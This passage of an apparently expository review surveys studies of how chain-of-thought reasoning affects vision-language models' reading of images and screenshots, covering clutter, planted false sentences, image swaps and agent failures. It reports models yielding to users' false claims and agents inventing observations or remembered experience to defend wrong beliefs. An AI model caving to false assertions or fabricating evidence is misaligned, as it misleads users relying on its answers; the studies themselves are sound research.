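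This is evidence that the training harmed perception, but the reasoning and base models have different weights, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. Liu and colleagues therefore also varied the length within each of five models. They set token limits, and they extended reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when the model stopped. Their third method, steering, changes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes for each token at each layer. They averaged the hidden states over long traces and over short ones, and took the difference as a direction for length. They then added a multiple of it while the model reasoned:

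S′ = S + α (S_long − S_short)

Here S is the hidden state at one layer and α ranges from −0.15 to 0.15. A positive α lengthens the reasoning and a negative α shortens it.

Accuracy generally rose and then fell as reasoning got longer. It peaked with longer reasoning on MathVista than on a hallucination benchmark, where short or moderate reasoning did best. Leaving the reasoning block empty lowered accuracy on both kinds of task. All the reasoning tested was short, up to 600 tokens on the reasoning tasks and 300 on the perception tasks.

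Steering is an imperfect test of whether length affects accuracy. Pushing hidden states away from their usual values in either direction may make a model's answers worse, so accuracy could peak near the natural length even if length had no effect. The long traces also probably came from harder questions, in which case the steering direction would partly reflect difficulty as well as length. Liu and colleagues report a similar rise and fall in accuracy with their other length controls, so side effects of steering are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

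They also propose a combined measure of reasoning and hallucination, called RH-AUC. They test a model at n different lengths on 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions. For each length, R is the accuracy on reasoning and H the accuracy on perception, so a higher H means less hallucination. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1, sort the lengths by R, and calculate the area under the curve:

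RH-AUC = Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) · (Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ) / 2, summed from i = 0 to n − 2

Nine models scored between 0.46 and 0.63. The best was Ocean-R1-7B, which also wrote the shortest traces.

Opposite patterns can get the same score on this measure. If perception improves exactly in step with reasoning, the curve is a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the area under it is 0.5. If every gain in reasoning comes with an equal loss in perception, the line runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the area is still 0.5. So if Liu and colleagues rescaled each model separately, as the scores near 0.5 suggest, RH-AUC doesn't distinguish a complete trade-off from no trade-off, or reflect how accurate the model was to begin with. The curves of accuracy against length are more informative than the single number.

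### Clutter and misleading backgrounds

Screens are full of things unrelated to the task, so the effect of clutter matters for agents. Bae and colleagues started with 4,050 photographs of objects in nine classes, such as fish, dogs and vehicles, and used an image generator to add between one and four other objects. The added objects fitted the main object's class, a different class or none. Four reasoning models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then classified the main object.

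Accuracy fell as more objects were added, and it fell most when the objects fitted a different class. But the length of the reasoning changed by less than 10%, rising slightly in two models and falling slightly in the other two. In earlier work on language models, by contrast, irrelevant text made reasoning longer as well as worse.

One picture shows a ray, a flat fish. Without clutter, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking uses the ray's flat body and tail to identify the right class. When a tyre appears beside the ray, the model mistakes the ray for a sea slug, judges the tyre more prominent and answers "vehicle". The tyre seems to have changed both how the model identified the animal and which object it treated as the subject of the question. The second change is partly a fault of the question, since a large tyre could reasonably count as the main object.

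Bae and colleagues also counted the visual details in each reasoning trace. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was right more than 97% of the time when under 20% of the details concerned the added objects, and almost always wrong when over half did. Bae and colleagues suggest that the model decides by doing something like counting details. The correlation is weak support for this, because a model that has already chosen "vehicle" will naturally go on to describe the tyre.

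Within each condition, longer traces were less accurate, but Bae and colleagues do not claim that length caused the lower accuracy. One of their side experiments suggests that it didn't, at least on this simple task. When they wrote a thinking budget into the prompt, whether 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, the models reasoned for substantially longer than they did without one, but their accuracy barely changed.

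Thinking did lower accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which some waterbirds appear over land and some landbirds over water. The models had to say which kind of bird each picture showed. When the background matched the bird, thinking changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. When the background conflicted, accuracy fell from 86.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to 76.4% for its thinking variant, and from 81.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 63.0% for R1-OneVision, a reasoning model built on it. The two models in each pair have different weights. Accuracy fell by only 4.2 and 4.4 points for Intern-S1-mini and GLM-4.1V, which ran with thinking on and off in the same weights. Training may therefore account for much of the larger drops, but thinking itself probably accounts for some of the harm.

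In one trace, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking classifies an image of a bird flying over yellow flowers. It identifies the bird as resembling a plover or another shorebird, and shorebirds as waterbirds. It then bases its answer on the habitat and outputs "landbird", even though the bird's appearance gave it enough evidence to answer correctly.

### Where thinking helps

The results in *VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, mostly favour thinking. The benchmark has about 19,000 four-option picture puzzles at three levels. At Level 1, the model finds the patch that fills a hole in a photograph, or matches a heavily masked photograph to the original. At Level 2, it completes a three-by-three grid of pictures in which one attribute, such as colour, count or orientation, follows a rule. Level 3 combines several attributes. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing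 would score 25.

| Model | Level 1, off | Level 1, on | Level 2, off | Level 2, on | Level 3, off | Level 3, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B | 23.9 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 39.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 | 37.2 | 23.5 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 23.6 | 31.2 | 28.3 | 46.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |

Without thinking, these models scored little better than chance. Thinking improved their scores at every level, except that MiMo-VL tied at Level 3. The Qwen comparisons used separate thinking and instruct variants, so training may again explain part of the difference. GPT-5 gained 2.8 points at Level 2 and 1.5 at Level 3 when moved from low to high effort. Its Level 1 result is unclear because the paper gives two scores for high effort, one slightly above the low-effort score and one slightly below.

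The effect of thinking varied widely by attribute, which the averages don't show. Thinking raised Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy from 26.2% to 88.0% when every picture in a row shared a colour, but accuracy fell from 26.8% to 23.0% when they shared an orientation. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues also tested whether models could read one attribute of one picture. GPT-5 identified the colour 97.6% of the time, but the orientation only 49.6%. The rule was equally simple for both attributes. Reasoning can apply it to colours the model reads correctly, but can't make up for misread orientations.

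In *When to Think and When to Look*, Bi, Bellos and colleagues (2025) tested ten variants of the InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL models on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with images in 30 subjects, and sampled ten answers to each question. Thinking raised average accuracy at every model size, with the largest gains for the smaller models, but it did not help in every subject. The thinking runs had a limit of 32,768 tokens and the instruct runs 16,384, but the main conclusions held when both had the lower limit.

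Thinking helped most in subjects whose questions call for calculation or several steps, such as physics, mathematics and engineering. In literature, history, art and music, the larger instruct variants often matched or beat the thinking ones. Bi and colleagues suggest that these questions depend on recognition, so long reasoning mainly adds noise. This is plausible, but they show the subject results as scores relative to the other models, so the size of the harm is hard to judge.

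In another of their examples, a 32B thinking model fails all ten times on a question that the instruct variant answers correctly with a single token. If the thinking model had even a 50% chance of answering correctly each time, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about one in a thousand. They picked the example from many questions, so it is little evidence of how often this happens, but it does suggest that the failure isn't just bad luck in sampling.

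### Reasoning that never ends

Malagurski Törtei and colleagues counted a response as wrong if the model repeated itself or reached its output limit before answering. This pushed some scores with thinking below chance. For example, on one Level 1 task, which shows only the edges of objects, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 16.7% with thinking and 23.3% without.

This may be the main way thinking fails in small models. In *You Only Think Once*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3.5, which can think or answer directly with the same weights. On the 3,040 problems of MathVision, thinking lowered accuracy from 15.3% to 14.0% for the 0.8B model and from 44.2% to 40.1% for the 2B model, but raised it from 65.9% to 68.3% for the 4B model. On average across six benchmarks, thinking made almost no difference to the 2B model but added 6.5 points for the 4B model.

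Tan and colleagues report that the models were usually right when they finished thinking. They failed mainly when their reasoning looped or used up its budget before reaching an answer, and a bigger budget didn't fix this. The smallest model wrote the most, averaging 17,300 tokens per problem across the benchmarks, compared with 9,100 for the 4B model. Tan and colleagues attribute the endless reasoning partly to visual load, which rises when a problem puts its premises in the diagram instead of the text. When a diagram is ambiguous, the model inspects it again and may never settle on one reading.

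Some of the unfinished traces contained a usable answer, since forcing the 0.8B model to give one raised its MathVision score from 14.0% to 22.4%. Qwen3-VL-4B's repetitive reasoning on AndroidWorld looks like the same problem in phone tasks.

### From still images to dense screenshots

Longer reasoning helps most when a model can read the relevant features reliably and has to combine them. It tends to be useless or harmful when the answer depends on recognition, when the surroundings suggest a different answer, or when the model can't see the detail that matters. Small models also risk never finishing their reasoning.

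Dense screenshots often don't meet these conditions, because the controls are small and the encoder captures them in little detail. GPT-5's results on VisRes suggest that a sharper image may help more than extra reasoning. When Malagurski Törtei and colleagues enlarged the images from 512 to 2,048 pixels a side, its accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points depending on the level, whereas high reasoning effort added less than 3 points over low effort. Unusually long reasoning about a control's text or position may mean the agent needs a closer view.

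The results on clutter apply less directly to screenshots. An instruction such as "click Save" names its target, while the models in the experiment with added objects had to decide which object was the main one. Clutter is more likely to mislead an agent when the instruction gives only a goal and several controls might serve it. The agent might then infer an icon's meaning from its surroundings, much as the model identified the bird based on a field of flowers.

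Of these findings, the rates are the least applicable to current commercial agents, because most of the models tested are small and no test in this group measured how often such an agent abandons a correct reading of a screen. An agent also receives a new screenshot after acting on its reading, so unlike a model answering a single question, it has a chance to notice a mistake. The maze example shows that it may repeat the misreading instead.

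## Experiments that plant an error or swap the image

When Qwen3.8-Max misread the same maze twice, either its earlier text or poor vision could have caused the repeated error. Researchers can rule out poor vision by planting a false sentence in the reasoning of a model that reads the image correctly on its own. If the model then does worse than with a harmless sentence in the same place, the false content caused the difference. Comparing long and short traces cannot establish this.

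### One false sentence

Lyu and colleagues ran this experiment with 3,000 questions and ten open-weight models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. A third of the questions ask about the colour, material or state of something in an everyday photograph, a third are about charts, and the rest are competition mathematics problems that the model has to read from page images.

Each model answered every question under four conditions. In one, nothing was added. In the other three, the model's reasoning began with an inserted sentence that was neutral, true or false, and the model continued writing from there. When the question was about the colour of a tennis player's shorts, the true sentence called them black and the false one called them blue. When it was about the sum of two bars in a chart, the false sentence misstated one bar's value, which changed the sum from 0.46 to 0.57.

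Lyu and colleagues scored each model only on the questions it answered correctly both with nothing added and with the true sentence. Call this set C. Let a⁺ be the true answer and a⁻ the answer that the false sentence implies. After the false sentence,

recovery = (number of questions in C answered a⁺) / |C|

adoption = (number of questions in C answered a⁻) / |C|

Any remaining responses gave some other answer or never finished.

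For Qwen3.5-9B, C contains 829 of the 1,000 photograph questions. After the false sentence, the model gave the true answer to 323 of them (39.0% recovery), the implied answer to 475 (57.3% adoption) and another answer to 31. After the neutral sentence, it answered 783 correctly (94.5%), so the false content reduced its correct answers by about 460.

The neutral result is a better baseline than 100% because Lyu and colleagues selected questions that the model got right twice, and with random sampling it would get some wrong on a third try anyway. The neutral sentence, "Let me carefully examine the image to answer the question", is not perfectly neutral, since it raised average accuracy over all the photograph questions from 81.7% to 84.8%. A blander sentence might have given a slightly lower baseline, but that could hardly account for a gap of 55 points.

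The table gives the averages for the ten models, in percent.

| Result on questions in C | Photographs | Charts | Rendered mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after neutral sentence | 94.3 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Recovery after false sentence | 49.8 | 69.1 | 77.6 |
| Adoption after false sentence | 46.0 | 19.8 | 14.3 |

The models varied widely. On photographs, Gemma-4-26B recovered 84.0% of the time and ERNIE-4.5-VL only 16.2%.

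Unclear photographs explain little of this. On the 544 photograph questions that all ten models solved unaided, average recovery was still only 56.5%. It was 47.5% on questions where a model had given its unaided answer a probability of at least 0.99, although that group was small for some models.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that models recover more often on charts and mathematics because a false number contradicts the one printed in the image and tends to produce an odd result, whereas in a photograph blue shorts are as plausible as black ones. Recovery may also be lower on photographs because the false sentence states the answer outright, so the model can answer without reasoning further. For example, when the sentence "The boy's hair is long" was planted for a photograph of a short-haired boy, InternVL3.5-8B immediately gave "long" as its final answer. In that case the model thought too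 little after the error. The chart results suggest that this is not the whole explanation, since models recovered more often when they only had to read off the false number (74.4%) than when the question took several steps (67.7%).

Models that recovered seldom mentioned the conflict. Claude and Gemini, serving as annotators, labelled 3,000 of the traces. Among those that ended in the true answer, Claude found an explicit correction in only 21% and Gemini in only 26%. In more than half, the model used the true fact without referring to the false sentence. A model may therefore have checked successfully even if its trace shows no correction.

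### The same evidence as text

Lyu and colleagues also replaced each image with text containing the same fact: a description of the scene, the chart's data as a table, or the original wording of the mathematics problem. On questions that a model could solve in both forms, average recovery rose from 50% to 86% for photographs, from 69% to 79% for charts and from 78% to 87% for mathematics. Qwen3.5-9B's recovery on photographs rose from 40% to 95%. These models can correct a false sentence in their own reasoning, but they do so more reliably when the contrary evidence is text rather than an image.

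The descriptions made the task easier in a way that has little to do with checking. If a description calls the boy "short-haired", the model doesn't have to find that detail in the image, and the description contradicts the planted sentence almost word for word. Some descriptions were also less natural than others. They were written without access to the questions, so some left out the crucial detail, and Lyu and colleagues added it in an extra clause. Of the 500 questions for which they recorded this, 110 needed the clause. The average gap between text and image was 48.7 points on those 110 and 30.5 points on the other 390, so the added clauses widened the gap but did not create it.

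Rendered mathematics gives the cleanest comparison because the page image and the text contain the same words. The gap averaged 8.6 points, and only five of the ten models had a statistically clear advantage with text. High recovery from the page images left less room for a gap, but the models still seem to have less trouble checking print in an image than checking a colour or shape that hasn't been described in words.

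Qwen3.6-35B was the exception, recovering more often from images than from text on both photographs (59% against 52%) and charts (79% against 70%). Its responses about the boy's hair suggest a reason. When given the image, it located the hair, wrote down coordinates and then judged the length, but with the text it ended its reasoning right after the planted sentence and answered "long". If this is typical, recovery depends partly on whether the model keeps reasoning after the planted sentence.

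### Wording, placement and size

The effect of the same false claim depended on how Lyu and colleagues phrased it and where they put it. The table gives recovery, in percent, on a subset of 250 photograph questions.

| Model | Plain sentence in reasoning | With "Looking at the image" | Plain sentence in user's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 83.6 | 79.5 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.6 | 40.6 | 33.7 |
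| GLM-4.1V-9B | 58.3 | 40.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 51.5 | 36.6 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.3 | 35.4 | 69.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.2 | 42.2 | 24.1 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 47.5 | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.5 | 21.8 | 68.0 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 16.9 | 4.5 | 63.5 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 15.1 | 1.4 | 61.9 |

When the false sentence opened with "Looking at the image", average recovery fell from 47% to 34%. The drop was often larger in mathematics. Qwen3.6-35B's recovery fell from 85% to 43% on a set of 500 problems.

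One of these problems asks for x if 2⁸ = 4ˣ, and the planted sentence gives the exponent on the left as 10. When the sentence is stated plainly, MiMo-VL-7B writes the equation with the 8 from the page and correctly answers 4. When the sentence begins with "Looking at the image", the model works from 2¹⁰ and answers 5. It may treat the reported observation as if it had checked the image. Reasoning models often write such phrases themselves, so a misreading they phrase this way may be especially hard to correct.

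Moving the sentence to the user's prompt raised the average only slightly, from 47% to 52%, but individual models shifted in opposite directions. Kimi-VL-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-VL, which nearly always followed the claim in their own reasoning, mostly rejected it when it came from the user. Gemma-4-26B did the reverse. Following its own reasoning and complying with a user therefore appear to be separate tendencies in a model. Complying with a user is also less clearly a mistake, since the user may know something the image doesn't show.

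Larger models recovered more often, though the increase was uneven. In the Qwen3.5 family, the recovery rate on photographs was 14% at 2 billion parameters, 37% at both 4 and 9 billion, and 50% at 35 billion. Gemma-4-26B did far better than the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model despite being smaller, so training probably matters at least as much as size.

### Changing the image partway through

A planted sentence tests a model on words it did not write. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the model's own reasoning and changes the image. Its method, VisualSwap, uses 800 pairs of images that look almost alike but differ in a detail that changes the answer. The pairs come from MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision and MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU), with 200 from each.

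The model first reasons about one image. The researchers then replace it with the other, add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the model continue. A model that really looks again should give the answer for the new image. The table gives percentage accuracy with and without the swap.

| Model | Instruct, no swap | Instruct, after swap | Thinking, no swap | Thinking, after swap |
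|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 | 46.6 | 76.0 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 | 61.8 | 84.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 70.5 | 49.6 | 81.1 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 81.1 | 61.3 | 88.8 | 34.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 63.3 | 29.0 | 79.9 | 19.6 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4 | 21.4 | 69.8 | 27.4 |

The thinking variant started with higher accuracy in every pair but lost more of it, about 50 points on average compared with 24 for the instruct variants. It ended up less accurate in every pair except Kimi-VL's.

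After the swap, the 8B and 235B thinking variants of Qwen3-VL scored about the same, which is consistent with Shi and colleagues' conclusion that scale does not help. Among the instruct variants, however, the 235B model scored almost 15 points higher than the 8B model.

The largest thinking model's accuracy fell steadily from 88.8% when Shi and colleagues kept none of its earlier reasoning to 34.1% when they kept the most. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because the later parts of a trace also contain more of its conclusions.

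A user request to check the new image worked far better than the model's own "wait". After the request, the largest thinking model answered 85.4% of the questions correctly, and the 8B thinking model answered 67.5%. Both could evidently read the new image with their old reasoning still in the conversation, but they often failed to use it when they continued writing without a request.

Images do not normally change in the middle of a model's reasoning, so a model's failure to notice a swap is easier to excuse than its failure to notice its own misreading. A screenshot agent receives each new screenshot in a new message between turns, so the version with a user request is closer to how such an agent works. The results of that version are much more encouraging.

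### What keeps a model on its old answer

*Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used the same 800 pairs to find out which part of the old reasoning matters. It tested 16 models and kept only the pairs for which a model could solve both images separately. Before the model continued under the new image, a program edited its old reasoning. One version removed the sentences that carried evidence, such as measurements and deductions, and another removed a similar amount of other text.

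With the old reasoning intact, the models gave the answer for the old image 79% of the time and the answer for the new image 14%. Deleting the evidence from the reasoning reversed this, to 15% and 60%, while deleting other text barely changed it (77% and 16%). Deleting only the stated final answer barely changed how strongly the models preferred the old answer. The specific claims in the old reasoning seem to matter more than its length or its conclusion.

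However, the program counts any sentence as evidence if it contains a number, a word such as "left" or "line", or a connective such as "so" or "because", so deleting all the evidence may leave little about the problem. Without the old evidence, 27% of the responses matched neither answer, up from 8%, so removing false claims from the context does not ensure that the model reads the new image correctly.

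Fan and colleagues also find thinking variants more vulnerable. When the models continued their own reasoning after the swap, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the old answer 56% of the time, compared with 28% for the instruct version. At 32B, the figures were 47% and 20%.

Fan and colleagues found more mixed results for a fresh turn than Shi and colleagues did. In their test, the user repeated the question with the new image but didn't ask for a check. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the new answer only 22.6% of the time and the old answer 7.0% of the time, so about 70% of its responses matched neither. Attachment to the old reading cannot explain most of those failures, and some may be responses that never reached an answer. In the same test, the newer Qwen3.5-27B, with thinking off, and the instruction-tuned Gemma-4-31B each gave the new answer 88.0% of the time. Within each model family, larger versions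 gave the new answer more often than smaller ones, a more favourable result for scale than VisualSwap's.

### A misleading start and the word "but"

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hint of doubt could make a model rely on the image again after false text had misled it. They used five open-weight models, all trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, and asked questions mostly about counting and spatial relations. They began each model's reasoning with text that favoured a randomly chosen wrong option. In a second version, they added a corrective phrase such as "but I think".

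The misleading start lowered accuracy substantially, and adding the corrective phrase restored much of it. When the opening text favoured the right option, the text raised accuracy and the added phrase lowered it. This suggests that the models were following the text, including its cue to switch answers. If they had taken "but" as a cue to check the image, the phrase should not have lowered accuracy after a correct start.

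When the models were given an "I'm not sure" option, they chose it less than 10% of the time on average after a misleading start, and their accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell.

Some models still answered correctly after a misleading start, but their reasoning often supported a different answer, according to a judge model. These mismatches were most common in the models that best resisted the misleading text. This execution gap helps here because the final answer does not follow the faulty reasoning. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale. The reasoning settled on the false answer in 2,914 of their traces, but the final answer was still true in 742 of those. Reasoning that settled on the true answer was followed by a false final answer only 22 times.

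Shi and colleagues left out closed models because their test requires control over the model's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues worked around this by prompting OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro to start from the misleading text. These models lost less accuracy than the open-weight ones, and their answers agreed with their reasoning more often. The comparison is imperfect because a model may treat text from a user differently from its own, as Gemma-4-26B did in the planted-sentence test. The commercial models still made similar mistakes. In a related test, one of them reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit a misleading caption.

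### False claims from the user

Testing how a commercial model handles a user's false claim requires only sending it a message. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.2 and Mistral Small 4 this way. It repeated image questions that a model had answered correctly, this time with the user pressing for a wrong answer in one of five ways.

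A flat assertion worked best, leading the models to the wrong answer 58% of the time on average. Appeals to authority or to what other people thought worked less well. Across all five kinds of pressure, the rate ranged from 17% for Gemini 3 Flash to 60% for Mistral Small 4. When the claim came in a second message, after the model had given its correct answer, the rate fell from 37% to 11% for Grok 4.2 but rose from 40% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Having correct reasoning in the conversation evidently protects some models but not others. Longer reasoning was not consistently linked to giving in.

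Islam and colleagues then ran something like the planted-sentence test in reverse. They took cases where a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, leaving the user's false claim in place. On MathVision, 79.2% of the answers became correct again. On PathVQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about pathology images, only 31.4% did.

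The MathVision result is good evidence that the reasoning, whether correct or not, helps determine the answer when a problem takes several steps. The PathVQA result is harder to interpret because guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so some of the answers the model abandoned were probably just guesses.

### Real errors and real screens

Models might handle their own mistakes differently from planted ones. Fan and colleagues checked this using questions that four Qwen3-VL models had answered wrongly. They asked each model to look again at the same images, with its faulty reasoning either kept or removed.

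| Model | Errors corrected, reasoning kept (%) | Errors corrected, reasoning removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 34.7 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 20.8 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 42.3 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 25.6 | 52.0 |

Keeping the faulty reasoning lowered every model's score by 18 to 26 points, with larger drops for the thinking variants. Removing the reasoning gives the model a fresh attempt, so some of the corrections are due to luck. The errors probably include bad calculations as well as misreadings. Still, this is the best evidence in the group that the effect of planted errors carries over to natural ones.

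The "wait" sentence added in VisualSwap is not very artificial either. The two Qwen3-VL thinking models that Shi and colleagues examined wrote such sentences unprompted in more than 90% of their responses. When the researchers swapped the image at one of the model's own "wait" sentences instead of adding theirs, accuracy was about the same for the thinking models and lower for the instruct models.

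A more serious limitation is that none of these experiments had a model operate software from screenshots. Screenshots share features with each kind of image that Lyu and colleagues used. Labels, prices and dates are printed text, like the numbers in the charts and mathematics problems, where the models recovered roughly 70% to 80% of the time. A switch's position or a greyed-out button is more like the colours and states in the photographs, where the models recovered about half the time. If the pattern carries over, an agent will find it harder to correct a false belief about a control's state than one about its label.

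## What the reasoning of failing screenshot agents shows

Ding and colleagues studied false beliefs that agents formed on their own, unlike the false sentences that researchers wrote for the planted-error experiments. The agents were working on TuringSpace, the set of screen puzzles that includes the maze and the chair and dog. In 293 failed attempts, the agents usually questioned the false belief at some point but rarely gave it up. Because the study covered only failed attempts, it can't show how often reasoning corrects a mistake.

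### Puzzles that test spatial reading

Each of the 125 TuringSpace puzzles is a web page with a scene and a written instruction. The agent looks at 1920×1080-pixel screenshots, clicks and drags, and then presses a Verify button to submit its answer. The page checks only one submission.

The puzzles fall into five groups of 25. In one group, the agent must work out how objects in a 3D scene relate to each other, such as which ones stand behind a cylinder. In another, it must imagine a fold, a rotation or a view from another side. In closed-loop puzzles, the agent moves or turns objects and sees the result each time. Planning puzzles have dead ends, or involve processes such as falling and rolling that the agent must predict. In the last group, the agent steps through up to 16 frames and tracks moving objects.

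A program generates each puzzle from a random seed, along with a solution and a checker. Every cue appears on the screen at some point, and there is no time limit. Three of the researchers, who had not built or reviewed the puzzles, solved 94.1% of them, taking 33 seconds on average. The sample is small, and the researchers are probably better at the puzzles than most people, but their scores show that the screen gives enough information to solve them.

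### From a first mistake to the final answer

The study of wrong beliefs covers Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B. These models reason at length, and because their weights are open, researchers can read their full output. Each model made one attempt at every puzzle, and 293 of the 375 attempts failed. Qwen3.8-27B solves about 6% of the puzzles, so it probably accounts for about 40% of the failures.

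The median failed attempt has 11,600 thinking tokens over six steps, and the longest has about 202,000. Ding and colleagues read a sample, wrote labeling instructions based on the patterns they found, and had Claude Opus 5.5 label every attempt. The model received the reasoning in numbered passages, along with the actions, the correct solution and the cause of the failure. For each attempt, it identified the decisive wrong belief and the passage where that belief first appeared. One author checked the labels of 50 attempts and agreed with 92%.

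In 68% of the attempts, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps. Only 18% of the thinking in the median attempt came before that point, so most of the reasoning followed the mistake. The timing alone doesn't prove much, because the first screenshot often shows the whole puzzle and correct beliefs probably form early too. The judge also knew what the mistake was, which makes an early hint of it easier to recognise.

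The table gives how far the models got in revising the belief. Each row includes the attempts in the rows below it.

| What the reasoning did | Attempts | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned the wrong belief | 262 | 89.4 |
| Worked out the right solution | 58 | 19.8 |
| Gave up the wrong belief | 22 | 7.5 |
| Ended with the right belief | 19 | 6.5 |

An attempt counts as questioning if the right alternative appears anywhere in it, even as one untested option in a list. To count as working out the solution, the model had to state the right answer, or most of it, and support it with an observation or a calculation. In 36 of the 58 attempts that worked out the solution, the model went back to its wrong belief.

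Those 36 attempts, 12% of the failures, are overturned readings. Stopping earlier might have prevented some of these failures, as with the chair and dog. In the 235 attempts that never reached a supported solution, stopping earlier would have helped only if the model guessed correctly.

In one attempt, Qwen3.8-27B had to select the pumpkins that were mostly hidden behind other objects. It assumed that a brick wall hid the lower half of any pumpkin behind it, and that half hidden counted as mostly hidden. It never questioned these assumptions, and when it paused to be careful, it restated them and applied them again. One of the pumpkins it selected was only about a third hidden.

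### The ball on the cylinder

Qwen3.8-Max came much closer to the right answer in a scene of toys on a checkerboard floor. The task was to select the three toys directly behind a red cylinder. An orange cone, a green cube and a blue cube stood behind the cylinder, and a purple ball rested on top of it.

The model first counted the ball as a toy on the floor behind the cylinder, which made four toys when the instruction asked for three. In its next reading, the ball appeared to rest on the cylinder, which would leave three toys, the cone and the two cubes. The model wrote that this "resolves count".

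At this point, both the ball's appearance and the number in the instruction supported the right answer. But the model's reasoning also included a claimed memory of puzzles in this style, in which toys never sit on top of one another. The model therefore concluded that the ball must be on the floor. It selected the ball, the cone and the green cube, and failed.

Nothing on the page indicated that toys could not be stacked. The model may have seen similar scenes in training, and its rule may have been true of them. Its mistake was to give a general expectation more weight than two pieces of evidence from the puzzle. All of this happened in the first step, from one unchanged screenshot, so the model had the evidence throughout.

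### Three behaviours that keep a belief in place

Ding and colleagues call the appeal to remembered puzzles a hallucinated prior experience. The label applied only when a model asserted, without support from the screen, how such puzzles usually work and used that assertion to choose or confirm an answer. The judge found this in 66% of the failed attempts.

Invented observations were more common, at 74%. In these, the model describes something that supports its belief but is not on the screen, like the open passage in the maze. The most common form is a second look that repeats the first misreading. This may not be a defence of the belief, since poor vision alone could produce the same misreading twice.

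In 55% of the attempts, the model submitted an answer it was unsure of, either to see how the page would respond or in the hope of another try. Kimi K3 did this in a puzzle about a folded and punched sheet of paper. It first placed the fold in the middle, then correctly considered that it might be two-thirds of the way down. It decided it could not settle the geometry by reasoning, so it marked its best guess and submitted. The page checks only one answer, so submitting ended any chance of correcting a mistake. The agents' general instruction doesn't mention this limit, so hoping for a retry was not absurd.

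The three behaviours were more common in attempts that had rejected a correct solution, and in those with longer reasoning. The table gives the percentage of attempts with each behaviour. Ding and colleagues divided each model's attempts into quarters by number of thinking tokens.

| Behaviour | All failures | Rejected the right solution | Never questioned the belief | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter |
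|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented observation | 74 | 86 | 55 | 58 | 85 |
| Invented past experience | 66 | 89 | 16 | 41 | 85 |
| Submitted as a probe | 55 | 81 | 32 | 36 | 74 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that long reasoning defends a wrong belief instead of checking it. However, a behaviour counts if it occurs even once, and longer reasoning has more chances to include it. Suppose invented observations occur independently at a constant rate of r per token. Among attempts with L tokens, the share with at least one would be

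share = 1 − e^(−rL)

A share of 58% corresponds to rL = 0.87, and a share of 85% to rL = 1.90. Length alone could therefore explain the whole rise if the longest quarter of traces were, on average, about 2.2 times as long as the shortest quarter. For invented past experience, the ratio would need to be about 3.6. Ding and colleagues don't give the average length of each quarter, but differences of that size are plausible because the median trace is 11,600 tokens long and the longest is about 202,000.

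The same objection applies to the comparison between attempts that rejected the right solution and attempts that never questioned the belief. A model has to write more to work out an alternative, so the attempts that did this are probably longer. Harder puzzles may also lead to more reasoning and more invention. These behaviours are common in long failures, but the figures don't show that a model becomes more prone to them as it keeps thinking.

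### The robot vacuum

When a model did correct its belief, it almost always did so after a new screenshot showed that it could no longer solve the puzzle. In one example, a robot vacuum drives diagonally across a tiled floor, one tile per turn, and bounces off the walls. On each turn, the agent can wait or move one toy to a basket, and it fails if the robot swallows a toy.

Kimi K3 identified a cyan ball one tile above the robot. It predicted that the robot would move right once more before bouncing, which would leave the ball safe for that turn, so it pressed Wait to observe the bounce. But the robot was already on the last tile before the edge. It bounced onto the ball's tile, and the next screenshot showed in a banner that the robot had swallowed a toy.

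The model then considered that the robot might already have been at the wall, and it had been. Waiting to see what happens is a good way to test a belief when a mistake can be undone, but here the model lost the puzzle by running the test.

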